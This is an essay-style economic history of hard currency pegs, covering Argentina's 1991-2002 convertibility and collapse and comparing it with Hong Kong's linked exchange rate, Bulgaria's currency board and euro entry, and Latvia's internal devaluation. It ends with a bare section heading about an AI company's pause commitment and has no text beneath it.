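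Some doubt about the peg always remained, so interest rates were usually higher on peso loans than on dollar loans. Suppose a shopkeeper in Córdoba who earns 20,000 pesos a year wants to borrow $50,000 for a flat, and the bank offers her 14 per cent in pesos or 10 per cent in dollars. The dollar loan saves her 2,000 pesos a year while the peg holds. If the peg breaks and a dollar costs 3.40 pesos, as it did by the end of 2002, her debt grows from two and a half years' income to eight and a half. Economists use the term liability dollarization when people and firms with income in local currency borrow in dollars. By the late 1990s, firms that sold only at home had an even larger share of their debt in dollars than firms whose products competed with foreign ones.

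Regulators could have made banks hold extra capital against dollar loans to people like the shopkeeper. They never did, because the public would have taken such a rule as a sign that the regulators themselves expected a devaluation. One of their existing rules even tended to require more capital for peso loans than for dollar loans. It made banks hold more capital against loans with high interest rates, on the theory that a high rate signals a risky borrower, and peso loans carried high rates because of the risk of devaluation. At first the regulators used a more lenient scale for peso loans, but they dropped it in 1999, when investors were already worrying about the currency.

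The Treasury followed the same logic when it borrowed. Dollar bonds were cheaper, and paying extra to borrow in pesos would have made investors suspect that it was insuring itself against its own devaluation. Privatized utilities did not fully trust the peg, so the government let them set their tariffs in dollars. Galiani and colleagues add that the new tariffs could rise with American prices, whereas the old formula had tracked Argentine prices.

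Other policies had the same effect unintentionally. Since the Convertibility Law banned indexed contracts, a lender who wanted protection from inflation over ten years had little choice but to lend in dollars. In 1994 a pension reform let workers pay their contributions into private funds. The government still had to pay existing pensioners, so it borrowed, mostly in dollars, to replace the lost contributions. The reform thus replaced obligations to future pensioners, which Congress could adjust, with fixed dollar debts to bondholders.

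Galiani and colleagues call the general pattern "doubling the bet". They argue that at each moment of doubt, the government could leave the peg, stay and partly insure against the risks, or stay and raise the exit cost. The first such moment came in 1992, when the trade surplus turned into a deficit, share prices fell and reserves briefly shrank. Even people in government discussed whether the peg should be temporary. The government reaffirmed the link to the dollar, and confidence returned. After 1995 it insured the banks against a run, but it never insured anyone against a change in the exchange rate.

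The peg was a reasonable choice in 1991. Galiani and colleagues point out that in models like Flood and Isard's, the best penalty for abandoning a rule is higher when the temptation to inflate is strong and lower when large shocks are common. At the time, everyone remembered the inflation and few people were thinking about shocks. The benefits of a strict rule would also arrive within months, while the risks were years away.

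A high penalty for breaking a promise does little harm to society only if it falls on the officials who break it. In Argentina, the losses from devaluation would fall on shopkeepers who had borrowed in dollars, their banks and the banks' depositors. De la Torre and colleagues also found that dollar debts made confidence in the peg less stable. In calm months, people believed that no government would devalue because the result would be ruinous, and peso interest rates fell almost to dollar levels. In a crisis, fear of that ruin led people to sell pesos, and the gap between peso and dollar rates widened sharply.

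### Recession at a fixed exchange rate

After Russia defaulted in August 1998, lenders pulled back from poorer countries. The prices of Argentina's exports fell. Early in 1999 Brazil abandoned its own peg, and the price of a dollar there rose by 70 per cent. The dollar was also rising against the euro, and the peso rose with it. An Argentine exporter who had kept the same peso prices now charged far more in Brazilian or European money.

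Estimates of how overvalued the peso was varied widely. In spring 2000 Goldman Sachs put the figure at 7 per cent, JP Morgan at 13 and Deutsche Bank at 17. Guillermo Perry and Luis Servén of the World Bank later estimated about 50 per cent. With the exchange rate fixed, Argentina could correct the overvaluation only if its prices fell relative to foreign ones. Argentine prices fell by about 4 per cent from 1999 to 2001, while American prices rose by 2 or 3 per cent a year. At that pace Argentina would have closed a gap of 15 per cent in about four years and a gap of 50 per cent in more than ten, provided the dollar stopped rising. Meanwhile, unemployment rose from about 13 per cent in 1998 to over 15 per cent in 2000.

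The overvalued peso also hid the size of the public debt. At the end of 2000 the government owed about 51 per cent of a year's output, nearly nine tenths of it in foreign currencies. If a dollar had cost 1.50 pesos and other prices had stayed the same, the figure would have been

51 × (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1) ≈ 74 per cent

Perry and Servén's more careful estimate for 2001 adds a similar amount, 24 points.

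Voters still strongly supported the peg. President Carlos Menem's government responded to Brazil's devaluation by proposing to adopt the dollar outright, and the main opposition party promised to keep the peg and won the election of October 1999. The new president, Fernando de la Rúa, raised taxes in January 2000, hoping that a smaller deficit would reassure lenders and revive growth, but the recession continued. In October his vice-president resigned over a bribery scandal, and by the end of the year foreign lenders had effectively stopped buying Argentine bonds.

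In December 2000 the IMF and others put together a rescue that officials advertised at $40 billion and called the *blindaje*, or shield. Hausmann and Velasco (2002) note in *The Argentine Collapse* that half of it was unspecified dealings with private lenders. The IMF's own part was about $14 billion, lent on the assumption that Argentina was short of cash rather than insolvent and that the world economy would improve in 2001.

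### How the rules came apart in 2001

Two economy ministers resigned in March 2001. The second had been in office for about two weeks and left when his proposed spending cuts met fierce opposition. De la Rúa then brought back Cavallo, and Congress gave him special powers.

Cavallo tried to restore growth without changing the official exchange rate. He taxed imports and subsidized exports, which for traders amounted to a devaluation of about 8 per cent. He also announced that the peso would track an average of the dollar and the euro once the two were worth the same. Investors saw that one peso no longer equalled one dollar for trade and began to fear that the same would soon be true of their savings.

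In April Cavallo changed the central bank's charter. Domestic bonds could make up at most one third of the bank's reserves, and until then government debt that it took as collateral for loans to commercial banks had counted towards that limit. The new charter no longer counted this debt, so the bank could lend as many pesos as it liked. Cavallo also pushed out the bank's president, Pedro Pou, whom investors regarded as a strict guardian of sound money.

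Argentina's central bank never exceeded the old limit. In 1847, ministers had given the Bank of England permission to exceed its own limit. The Bank never used it either, but the permission calmed a panic because Londoners wanted more notes. Argentines were trying to get rid of pesos, and the prospect of more pesos gave them another reason to sell quickly.

In April the government also pressed the banks to buy $2 billion of its bonds, and let them count the bonds towards their required liquid reserves. Banks' claims on the government rose from 15 per cent of their assets at the end of 2000 to more than 20 per cent a year later. A government default could now cause the banks to fail, after the country had spent six years protecting them from a run.

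In June the Treasury exchanged about $30 billion of bonds for ones that fell due later, at high interest rates. In July Cavallo promised to eliminate the deficit at once, and the government cut federal wages by 13 per cent. By late July IMF staff thought the peso was overvalued by as much as 15 per cent and that creditors would have to give up between 15 and 40 per cent of what Argentina owed them. The IMF nevertheless raised its total commitment to $22 billion in September.

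De la Torre and colleagues describe a government that preferred a small chance of rescue to a certain loss. Suppose that leaving the peg now would cost the country 100, and that a desperate measure has a one-in-ten chance of saving the peg but raises the cost to 110 if it fails. The expected cost of trying is 0.9 × 110 = 99, so even a minister who cared only about the public might try. A minister who expects to lose office in any exit has even more reason to try, since other people will bear the extra 10. Each failed attempt raises the cost of leaving and makes the next gamble easier to justify.

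### Printing money under another name

The ban on unbacked pesos did not force governments to balance their budgets while foreigners were willing to lend, although many people had expected it to. When foreigners stopped lending, the government drew on local banks and pension funds, and when those ran short too, it found a way around the ban.

The province of Buenos Aires began paying its bills with *patacones*, small bonds in denominations like those of banknotes. At least eight other provinces issued their own versions, and the federal government followed with the *lecop*. Economists call such paper quasi-money. Shops took it because people could use most of it at face value to pay taxes, so it never traded at a discount of more than about 10 per cent. Private employers also welcomed it, because paying workers in discounted paper let them cut wages that contracts and labour law otherwise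 protected.

By the end of December 2001, 2.7 billion pesos of quasi-money were in circulation, equal to about 26 per cent of the value of ordinary pesos. By March the amount had nearly doubled. The central bank had kept to the letter of the Convertibility Law, yet a substantial part of the money in circulation was not backed by dollars.

De la Torre and colleagues treat quasi-money as a symptom of provincial deficits. A governor who cannot borrow, cannot raise taxes in a recession and is afraid to fire teachers will pay them in paper the province issues itself. They think provinces would have done this even if Argentina had adopted the dollar, because a monetary rule cannot by itself remove a deficit. To prevent it, Argentina needed either a federal government willing to refuse provincial paper as payment for federal taxes or provinces able to cut spending quickly, and it had neither.

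### The run, the freeze and the default

De la Torre and colleagues used data from the fifty largest banks to find out what depositors feared. Between December 2000 and November 2001, peso current and savings accounts shrank by an average of 34 per cent, and fixed-term peso deposits by about 40 per cent. Dollar current and savings accounts grew by nearly 25 per cent, while fixed-term dollar deposits fell by only 5 per cent. Depositors first moved their money from pesos to dollars within the banks. They began to withdraw dollars as well in the middle of 2001, presumably because they foresaw that a devaluation would ruin the banks' borrowers.

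A bank's strength hardly affected its deposits during the crisis. Differences in banks' capital, bad loans and other characteristics accounted for 19 per cent of the explained variation in peso deposits before the crisis and less than 4 per cent during it. By November, 47 of the 50 banks had lost deposits, and foreign-owned banks fared about as badly as local ones. This fits a run on the currency much better than a run on weak banks, although the method cannot fully separate fear of devaluation from fear of a government default.

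In late November 2001 depositors withdrew more than $3.6 billion from the banks in three days. On 1 December the government limited withdrawals to $250 a week from each account. Argentines called this the *corralito*, or little fence, because money could move freely between banks but not out of them. On 5 December the IMF announced that it would not release its next loan instalment. Crowds protested against the freeze, rioting followed, and on 20 December President de la Rúa resigned. Three days later one of his successors declared a default on the foreign debt, and in early January 2002 another, Eduardo Duhalde, ended the peg.

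Duhalde first set the dollar at 1.40 pesos for foreign trade, but by the end of the year it cost 3.40. By then the government had also rewritten private contracts. It converted dollar loans at one peso per dollar and dollar deposits at 1.40, and it postponed repayment of fixed-term deposits. Both conversions included some adjustment for later inflation, but the government soon removed it from part of the loans.

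The two rates left every bank with a shortfall. A bank that had $100 of loans and $100 of deposits now had 100 pesos of loans and 140 pesos of deposits. The government, already bankrupt, promised to cover the shortfall with about 14.6 billion pesos of new bonds. A saver with $10,000 got a claim to 14,000 pesos, worth about $4,100 at the end-2002 exchange rate, before any adjustment for inflation. The shopkeeper did much better, because her $50,000 debt became 50,000 pesos, or less than $15,000.

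Output fell by 11 per cent in 2002, which brought the total decline since 1998 to nearly a fifth, and investment fell by more than a third. Unemployment passed 20 per cent, and more than half of the urban population was below the official poverty line that year. Growth returned in 2003 and ran at 8 or 9 per cent a year for the next few years. As in the 1930s, recovery came after the country left its peg, but output did not pass its 1998 level until 2005, and many savers never recovered what they had lost.

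### What brought the peg down

Michael Mussa, the IMF's chief economist until 2001, blamed the budget. Public debt grew by $15 billion between 1996 and 1998, when the economy was booming and a careful government would have been paying debt off. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reports that Argentina missed its deficit target every year from 1994, including years when the economy grew faster than planned. Courts also kept ordering the government to pay old debts, especially to pensioners. These debts added more than 2 per cent of output a year to what the government owed but did not appear in the deficit.

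Hausmann and Velasco attribute Argentina's debt problem mainly to the recession rather than to fiscal recklessness. Government spending excluding pensions and interest fell from 13.8 per cent of output in 1993 to 12.3 per cent in 1998. Most of the deterioration in the budget came from interest and from the pension reform, which reduced government revenue but built up savings in private funds. They calculated that if the economy had kept growing by 3 per cent a year from late 1998, public debt would have stayed below 40 per cent of output instead of rising to almost 50 per cent.

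As they acknowledge, Argentina could have grown at the rate in their calculation only if foreigners had lent it more than 6 per cent of its output every year, and nobody was offering to. A moderate deficit also does not settle whether the budget was sound enough for the peg. Under the peg, fiscal policy was the only tool left for fighting a recession, and only the government could rescue the banks, so it needed spare borrowing capacity that a country with its own money might have done without.

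Guillermo Calvo and two co-authors treat the loss of foreign lending, which they call a sudden stop, as the main cause of the crisis. In 1998 Argentina spent more abroad than it earned there, by about 5 per cent of output, and it had to close that gap when the lending stopped. The gap equalled almost a third of Argentina's trade, because imports and exports together were only 16 per cent of output. In Estonia, which had a currency board and traded much more relative to its output, a gap of that size equalled about a thirtieth of trade. A small export sector can close such a gap only if its prices fall a long way relative to the rest of the economy, and the peg prevented them from falling quickly.

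This account explains why an ordinary shock hit Argentina so hard, but it explains the timing less well. Perry and Servén found that the slowdown in lending hurt Argentina less than other Latin American countries in 1999, and that the sharp reversal of 2000 and 2001 came mainly from Argentina's own problems. Lenders left partly because they could already see the overvaluation and the debt.

Others blame the peg itself. The dollar was a poor choice for trade because the United States accounted for only about 15 per cent of Argentina's trade and the two economies did not rise and fall together. De la Torre and colleagues say this was always clear. Argentina chose the dollar because its citizens trusted it, which mattered more in 1991 than trade did.

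Steve Hanke and Kurt Schuler, economists who have long promoted currency boards, argue that Argentina never had an orthodox one, so no currency board failed there. Argentina's central bank could lend a little to banks, which an orthodox board cannot do, and Cavallo expanded that power in April 2001. Hanke and Schuler are right about the design, and the run did get worse after the charter changed. But a stricter board would have left the peso just as overvalued, the shopkeeper just as deep in dollar debt and the provinces just as short of cash. It would also have had less to lend to banks in 1995, when the peg nearly failed.

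The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concludes that Argentina's budget was too weak for its chosen exchange rate. That seems to explain why the peg broke, but not the scale of the damage. A comparison with Brazil suggests that private dollar debt made the damage worse. Brazil also had public debts and lost foreign lending at the same time, but its companies and households owed much less in unprotected dollars. When it gave up its peg in January 1999, its banks survived and its economy did not collapse. The comparison is rough, since Brazil left its peg early in its troubles and Argentina very late. Still, Argentina was late largely because its dollar debts made every government afraid to leave.

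### When Argentina could have left

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks Argentina might have been able to leave the peg with less damage in early 1994, though memories of hyperinflation were still fresh. It regards 1996 and 1997 as probably the last chance to leave without very serious damage. Money was flowing into the country, and the government had just shown in the Mexican crisis that it could act firmly. Peso interest rates were usually less than two percentage points above dollar rates, a sign that investors expected no more than a small fall if the peso floated. Such a fall would have done little harm to people with dollar debts, and might have encouraged them to borrow in pesos.

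Nobody in power wanted to try leaving the peg. Menem's prestige rested on it, and politicians have little reason to abandon a popular policy while it is working. In bad times they stay because leaving would by then do more damage than anyone will accept. The Evaluation Office thinks this is why most countries leave a peg only when events force them to.

The IMF could have raised the question of leaving the peg but hardly did. In an April 1997 paper, its staff hoped that a successful loan programme might create the conditions for an orderly exit, but nobody then worked out what those conditions were. In August 1999 the staff examined an exit and concluded that it would be "extremely difficult, if not chaotic". They did not discuss this with the Argentine authorities or the IMF's own board, partly because a leak could have started a run. That fear was reasonable, as the Swiss and British cases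 suggest, but it made the only people who could prepare an exit afraid to be seen doing so.

A second, more expensive chance to leave the peg came in early 2001, just after the first enlarged IMF loan had calmed investors, and perhaps again when Cavallo took office with strong support. Argentina still had large reserves, and the government had not yet filled the banks with its bonds. The Evaluation Office suggests that the country might have devalued, negotiated a debt reduction, and used the IMF's money to support the banks and the new exchange rate instead of the old one. Uruguay did something like this after its own crisis in 2002. It let its currency float, reduced the value of its government debt by about 20 per cent and kept paying its creditors throughout. However, Uruguay had fewer dollar debts, and its creditors had just seen what happened in Argentina. The Evaluation Office admits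 that there may have been no workable plan by 2001, but it faults the IMF for not drawing one up. It recommends that the IMF set "stop-loss rules" at the outset of a crisis, meaning criteria by which everyone can see when a strategy has failed.

### Four ways out

De la Torre and colleagues compare four routes that Argentina could have taken once the peg was in trouble.

| Route | Dollar debts and deposits | Main advantage | Main danger |
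|---|---|---|---|
| Let the peso float | Stay in dollars | The exchange rate corrects at once | Runs on the peso and the banks, mass insolvency |
| Convert contracts to pesos, then float | Become pesos | Borrowers with local income survive | Savers lose, and anyone who expects it will run |
| Adopt the dollar outright | Stay in dollars | Nobody has a devaluation to fear | Years of falling wages and prices |
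| Keep savings in dollars and create a new currency for payments | Stay in dollars | Savings are safe and wages can adjust | Borrowers with local income still suffer |

The fourth route, their own proposal, depends on the fact that Argentines saved in dollars but shopped in pesos. Well under a tenth of the money in current accounts was in dollars. The government could have declared all existing bank loans and deposits, including those in pesos, to be in dollars, then merged the pesos and quasi-monies in circulation into a single new currency and let it float. Depositors would have had no reason to run, because their savings would already have been in dollars. Wages, prices and taxes would have been in the new currency, which could fall until Argentine goods were competitive again.

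There is some evidence that this could have worked. Even during the worst of 2002, demand for pesos to spend stayed fairly steady. In Ecuador, where most banks were exposed to a government in default and many were insolvent, deposits began to recover as soon as the president announced in January 2000 that the country would adopt the dollar. But Ecuador's currency had already collapsed, so the country adopted the dollar at a very low rate. Argentina would have fixed its savings and debts in dollars while its prices were still too high. The shopkeeper in Córdoba would still have owed $50,000 while earning pesos that were meant to lose value.

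Hausmann and Velasco preferred converting dollar debts and deposits into pesos, to protect borrowers. They argue that devaluation alone could easily have made things worse, and that only conversion would have let the country devalue without bankrupting its borrowers. Hausmann had publicly recommended this in October 2001. The government did something similar in January 2002, but it was hardly a fair test of the idea, because a deposit freeze was already in place and borrowers and savers got different rates. De la Torre and colleagues doubt that any government could have carried out the conversion in better conditions. In calm times no minister would have abandoned the peg, the country's most popular promise, and even a rumour of the plan would have led depositors to withdraw their money, so conversion would have required a freeze.

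Adopting the dollar outright was the only option that would have let ministers keep their word, since it would have turned every peso into the dollar it was supposed to equal. De la Torre and colleagues think that doing so before 2001 would probably have prevented the run but prolonged the recession. The government considered it in 1999 and 2000, but the idea lost support, partly because Menem had proposed it and politicians had come to treat it as a sign of loyalty to him.

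## Hard pegs that held or ended in good order

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Bulgaria all replaced their currencies with the euro between 2011 and 2026, at the exchange rates they had been defending. Argentina's politicians talked about a similar switch to the US dollar but never made it. Hong Kong still has its own dollar, which it has pegged to the US dollar since 1983. Neither its peg nor the four European ones broke, though keeping them caused severe economic hardship in some of these places.

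### Hong Kong's link to the dollar

In September 1983, while Britain and China were negotiating over Hong Kong's future, a panic pushed the price of a US dollar to HK$9.60. In October the government set up a currency board at HK$7.80. Since then, the commercial banks that issue the territory's notes have had to hand over US dollars at that rate for every note.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), in effect the central bank, now lets the price of a US dollar move between HK$7.75 and HK$7.85. The HKMA's *How Does the LERS Work?* (Linked Exchange Rate System) describes what happens at these limits. At 7.85, banks can sell Hong Kong dollars to the HKMA for US dollars. They pay from their clearing accounts, whose total is called the Aggregate Balance. As this total shrinks, banks have less to lend one another, and short-term interest rates rise until people want to hold Hong Kong dollars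 again. At 7.75, the process runs in reverse. No official has to decide to raise interest rates, whereas British ministers hesitated for hours over doing so in September 1992.

Speculators found a way to profit from this automatic response. The HKMA counts four rounds of attack in 1997 and 1998, and in October 1997 the overnight interest rate briefly reached 280 per cent. By the summer of 1998 speculators were selling both Hong Kong dollars and share-index futures, contracts that would pay them if the stock market fell. They would gain on the currency if the peg broke, and on the futures if it held, because interest rates would jump and push share prices down. Suppose a fund paid HK$3 million a day in interest on borrowed Hong Kong dollars, and its futures earned HK$2 million for every point the index lost. If the index fell 1,000 points within a month, the fund would make HK$2 billion on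 the futures and pay about HK$90 million in interest.

Between 14 and 28 August 1998 the HKMA bought about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) of shares in the companies in the index, which rose by about 18 per cent. Critics complained that a government famous for leaving markets alone had become a leading shareholder in the territory's largest companies. The currency board's rules did not provide for the purchases, so the HKMA was using its discretion to protect a rule. It could afford to because Hong Kong had far more foreign reserves than the board required, partly from years of budget surpluses. It is hard to say how much the purchases achieved, because Russia defaulted in the same fortnight, and losses there and elsewhere soon forced many hedge funds to reduce their bets.

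In September the HKMA also explicitly promised banks that it would convert their clearing balances into US dollars at a fixed rate, and it opened a Discount Window, where banks could borrow overnight against the HKMA's own bills and notes. US dollars already backed these securities, so the lending did not create unbacked money, but it gave banks much more liquidity to draw on before interest rates spiked. The HKMA's *Review of Currency Board Arrangements in Hong Kong*, completed before the share purchases, had suggested similar improvements.

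The peg held, and the rest of the economy had to adjust. Consumer prices fell for more than five years, homes lost about two thirds of their value between 1997 and 2003, and unemployment passed 8 per cent. The government ran budget deficits in most of these years and paid for them from its savings, which Argentina could not do during its own recession.

Until 2005 the HKMA promised to buy Hong Kong dollars at 7.80 but did not promise to sell them at any particular price. Argentina's law had a similar gap, which Cavallo had hoped to use one day to let the peso rise. In Hong Kong the gap allowed investors to bet that the currency would rise along with China's. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong 2006*, the HKMA promised in May 2005 to sell at 7.75, to remove doubt about how far the currency might strengthen. It also moved the rate at which it would buy from 7.80 to 7.85.

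The HKMA acted on both promises in 2025. In early May investors were buying Hong Kong shares and several Asian currencies rose sharply. The exchange rate reached 7.75 four times, and the HKMA's *Report on Currency Board Operations* (2025) records sales of HK$129.40 billion. The Aggregate Balance almost quadrupled, from HK$44.6 billion to HK$173.4 billion, and the overnight interest rate fell nearly to zero. Traders then borrowed Hong Kong dollars cheaply and bought US dollars, which paid more interest. This pushed the rate to 7.85, and between late June and mid-August the HKMA bought back HK$119.95 billion in 12 operations. The balance shrank to about HK$54 billion and interest rates recovered. The HKMA had bought US dollars at 7.75 and sold most of them at 7.85, making roughly HK$1.5 billion.

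In 2026 the exchange rate stayed inside the band until at least 22 June, according to the HKMA's *Record of discussion of meeting of Exchange Fund Advisory Committee* (2026), so the HKMA had no duty to buy or sell. In September the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years, and the Hong Kong dollar weakened to about 7.847. The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, wrote on 6 October that the rate might reach 7.85 and that this would be normal for the system, according to 金融界's news report *香港金管局总裁，重磅发声！* (2026). He could discuss it openly because reaching the edge of the band triggers a known procedure rather than ending the peg. By 27 November the rate was back at about 7.837, according to METROHK's *日圓續弱，赴日購物成本未降；港元貼近弱方，供樓利息受壓* (2026).

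Hong Kong's reserves stood at US$437.1 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong's foreign currency reserves stay at 437.1 bln USD* (2026). They exceed the monetary base (notes, coins, clearing balances and the HKMA's bills and notes) by about two thirds, but equal only about 36 per cent of a broader measure of Hong Kong dollars that includes bank deposits. The HKMA could therefore redeem all the money it has issued, but not every deposit. The peg, which has no planned exit, still depends on most depositors keeping their money in Hong Kong dollars.

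### Bulgaria's board and the way into the euro

Bulgaria adopted its currency board after a collapse as bad as Argentina's in 1989. Banks had lent heavily to loss-making firms, and the central bank had created money to keep the banks open. More than a dozen banks failed in 1996. The dollar rose from about 70 leva at the start of that year to about 3,000 in February 1997. Consumer prices more than tripled in that month alone. Protests led to an early election. On 1 July 1997, with support from the IMF, the new government fixed the lev at 1,000 to the German mark. By the end of 1998, yearly inflation was below 2 per cent.

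Unlike Argentina in its good years, Bulgaria then ran budget surpluses in most years up to 2008 and cut its public debt from more than 70 per cent of output in 2000 to about 13 per cent in 2008. When foreign lending dried up after 2008, the currency board held, but unemployment rose from under 6 per cent to about 13 per cent by 2013. Average wages kept rising, so the economy adjusted more through job losses than through pay cuts.

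Low debt helped again in 2014, when a run brought down the fourth-largest bank and spread to another. A currency board can hardly lend to banks, so the government itself borrowed money and lent it to the second bank. A government already struggling to borrow, as Argentina's was in 2001, could not have done this.

Bulgaria planned its exit years ahead. In July 2020 it entered ERM II, the successor to the exchange-rate mechanism of 1992, where candidates for the euro must spend at least two years. BTA's timeline, *Bulgaria in the Eurozone*, shows that it promised to keep its currency board throughout, joined the EU's system of common bank supervision that October, and first aimed to adopt the euro in January 2024. High inflation delayed adoption. *Bulgaria adopts the euro* (Falagiarda, Gartner and Osterloh, 2025) records that Bulgaria became the euro area's 21st member on 1 January 2026. The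 conversion rate, 1.95583 leva to the euro, was the board's own, as European Newsroom (2026) notes. It was the original 1997 rate, restated after Germany had exchanged its marks for euros and Bulgaria had dropped three zeros from the lev. Euro entry also repaired the board's main weakness. The ECB's *Bulgaria joins the euro* (2026) announced that Bulgarian banks could now take part in the market operations through which the European Central Bank lends to banks.

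The budget has since become much weaker. EU rules limit deficits to 3 per cent of output, and Bulgaria's reached 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026). An escape clause for defence spending excused this. But in July 2026 the cabinet approved the first budget after euro entry, with a deficit target of 5.7 per cent. The finance minister had warned that the deficit would reach 7.4 per cent without new measures, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Cabinet approves 2026 Budget package with 5.7% deficit* (2026). In November the European Commission proposed to fine Bulgaria. The prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposal unfair and said it was the first of its kind under the EU's new rules, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*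 (2026).

The wish to qualify for the euro may have restrained Bulgaria's budget until the country was admitted. This would be another case of time inconsistency, since the other members can hardly take back their admission. But the timing only partly fits, because the deficit was already growing before entry. Radev blames a series of short-lived governments that held office while the currency board was still in force. Mediapool's *ЕК поиска процедура по свръхдефицит срещу България* reports that in June the Commission also asked for deficit procedures against Germany, Slovenia, Estonia and Latvia, so budget trouble was not confined to countries that had just joined.

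### Latvia cuts wages instead of the exchange rate

Latvia kept its currency, the lats, fixed to the euro under rules close to those of a currency board. *Latvia*, by the IMF economists Griffiths and John, describes the country's boom and bust, the most extreme in emerging Europe. Private credit grew from 40 per cent of output in 2003 to 90 per cent in 2007, mostly in foreign currency and with money from Nordic banks. In 2006 and 2007 Latvia's spending abroad exceeded its earnings there by over 20 per cent of output, about four times Argentina's gap in 1998. The government spent its booming tax revenue instead of saving it.

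House prices started falling in 2007. After the American bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Parex, the only large bank still owned by Latvians, lost a quarter of its deposits. Many depositors changed their money into foreign currency, and by November the reserves barely covered the monetary base.

The IMF wanted Latvia to consider all its options, including a band of 15 per cent on either side of the parity, like the one of August 1993, and early adoption of the euro, possibly at a lower exchange rate. EU officials ruled out immediate euro entry under the Maastricht treaty, and Latvia's authorities refused to give up the parity. Most private debt was in euros, so a devaluation would have hurt Latvian borrowers in the same way as the shopkeeper in Córdoba.

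In December 2008 the EU, the IMF, the Nordic countries and others promised €7.5 billion, more than 30 per cent of Latvia's output. In return Latvia had to become competitive by lowering its wages and prices, which economists call internal devaluation. Over three years the government raised taxes and cut spending by about 15 per cent of output. It cut pay across the civil service, and teachers' salaries fell close to the minimum wage. It also cut pensions, but the Constitutional Court reversed this. One government fell in February 2009. In June overnight interest rates rose above 30 per cent as investors bet on a devaluation. Parliament then passed another round of cuts, the lenders paid out €1.4 billion, and by the end of August reserves were about twice the monetary base.

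Latvia's output fell by 18 per cent in 2009 and by 25 per cent from peak to trough. Unemployment reached 20 per cent. In 2009 and 2010 about 70,000 more people left the country than arrived, out of a population of just over two million.

Wages fell by about 8 per cent between December 2008 and December 2010, while labour costs per unit of output fell by about 20 per cent. Output per worker must therefore have risen by about 15 per cent (0.92 ÷ 0.80 = 1.15), which Griffiths and John attribute to firms shedding labour. Prices fell by only about 4 per cent before rising again. People who lost their jobs, many of whom then emigrated, thus bore much of the adjustment that was supposed to come from wage cuts.

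### Was Latvia a success?

Latvia kept its peg, although Krugman had warned in December 2008 that it looked like the new Argentina. Output grew by more than 5 per cent in 2011, and Latvia joined the euro in January 2014 at the old parity. It drew only €4.1 billion of the €7.5 billion on offer, and Moore (2013), in *Latvia’s Economic Potential*, reports that it repaid the IMF several years early. At that point, he writes, critics stressed that unemployment and poverty were still high, while defenders thought that making the cuts early had laid the foundations for recovery.

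Much of the disagreement is about what to compare Latvia with. Griffiths and John argue that its output before the crisis was the product of a bubble, so measuring from the peak exaggerates the damage. Bakker (2018), also of the IMF, found that employment rates in the Baltic states had returned to their pre-crisis levels and that output per person was well above them. But Latvia's population shrank by about 12 per cent in the ten years after 2008, which would raise output per person by nearly 14 per cent if total output stayed the same. The IMF had also helped to design and fund the programme it was judging.

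Iceland let its currency fall by about half in 2008. It lost roughly a tenth of its output, and unemployment stayed below 10 per cent, but Icelanders with foreign-currency debts suffered badly, and the country kept capital controls for more than eight years. Latvia's programme saved the peg and spared borrowers a sudden jump in their debts. There is much weaker evidence that it did less harm to the country than a devaluation would have.

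The comparison with Argentina is uncomfortable for anyone who judges a peg by whether it survived:

| | Argentina, 1998–2002 | Latvia, 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Public debt before the crisis | 41% of output | About 10% of output |
| Outside support promised | About 8% of output (IMF only) | Over 30% of output |
| Fall in output | Nearly a fifth | About a quarter |
| Highest unemployment | Over 20% | About 20% |
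| Parity | Abandoned | Kept |

Latvia lost more output while keeping its peg than Argentina lost before and after breaking its own. But Latvia did not default, rewrite private contracts or freeze all deposits, though it did restrict withdrawals from Parex. Nordic banks also put new capital into their Latvian subsidiaries, unlike the foreign owners of Argentina's banks.

Estonia and Lithuania had true currency boards, and output in each fell by about 15 per cent in 2009. Neither borrowed from the IMF. Estonia, which had saved its budget surpluses during the boom, joined the euro in January 2011, and Lithuania followed in 2015.

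### Leaving for a stronger promise

A government has to keep a planned devaluation secret, but it can announce years ahead that it will adopt the euro at the existing pegged rate. A Bulgarian with 195,583 leva in the bank knew that they would become 100,000 euros, so she had no reason to sell them early. Bulgaria missed its first target date for joining the euro by two years without setting off a run. If Latvia had planned to join at a lower rate, an option the IMF discussed, savers would have had a reason to sell their lats before the change.

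A planned exit of this kind also makes austerity easier to bear, because people can see what it is for and roughly when it will end. In 1992 the Danish vote weakened several European pegs by putting the planned single currency in doubt. Many people feared in 2011 and 2012 that the euro would break up, but by then Latvia had made most of its cuts and its economy was growing again.

But a country needs other countries' consent to leave this way. The EU refused Latvia quick entry into the euro in 2008, when it would have helped most. Argentina could have adopted the dollar without asking anyone, but the Federal Reserve would have had no duty to lend to its banks. Adopting the euro also doesn't make later adjustment easier. A member that becomes overvalued still has to correct its wages and prices, as Latvia did, though it no longer has to fear a run on its currency.

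### How much credit the rule deserves

The HKMA's *Monetary Stability* cites the IMF's reasons people believe in Hong Kong's link: clear rules, large fiscal and foreign reserves, strong bank supervision, a flexible economy and prudent budgets. Only the first is part of the rule. A country with the other four could probably have kept inflation low under several arrangements.

Looking only at the pegs that lasted can make the rule seem more effective than it is. Suppose 200 countries adopt the same currency board, half with strong public finances and half with weak ones. Each decade, one in ten of the strong countries that still have their pegs loses them, as does one in two of the weak countries. After thirty years, about 73 strong countries and 12 weak ones still have their pegs. Someone who studied only those 85 would conclude that the rule works very well, and would miss the 88 weak countries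 where it failed.

Which pegs count as successes also depends on when the count is made. At the end of 1997 Argentina's would have qualified, since it had survived the Mexican crisis and the economy was growing by 8 per cent. Hong Kong's peg has lasted much longer, but it is still in place, and the HKMA has had to amend its rule. The records of Bulgaria and the Baltic states are complete because their currencies no longer exist.

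Bulgaria and Argentina are a fairly good test of how much a currency board can do on its own, because both adopted one in desperation, with inflation out of control and little trust in the government. Inflation collapsed within months in both countries, and the board deserves much of the credit. Over the following decade, Bulgaria paid down its debt while Argentina added to its own. The board may have encouraged Bulgaria's prudence, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Argentina had one too. Bulgaria also had the prospect of joining the EU and then the euro, which gave successive governments a reason to keep their budgets in order and, eventually, a way to give up the peg without breaking their promise.

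## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

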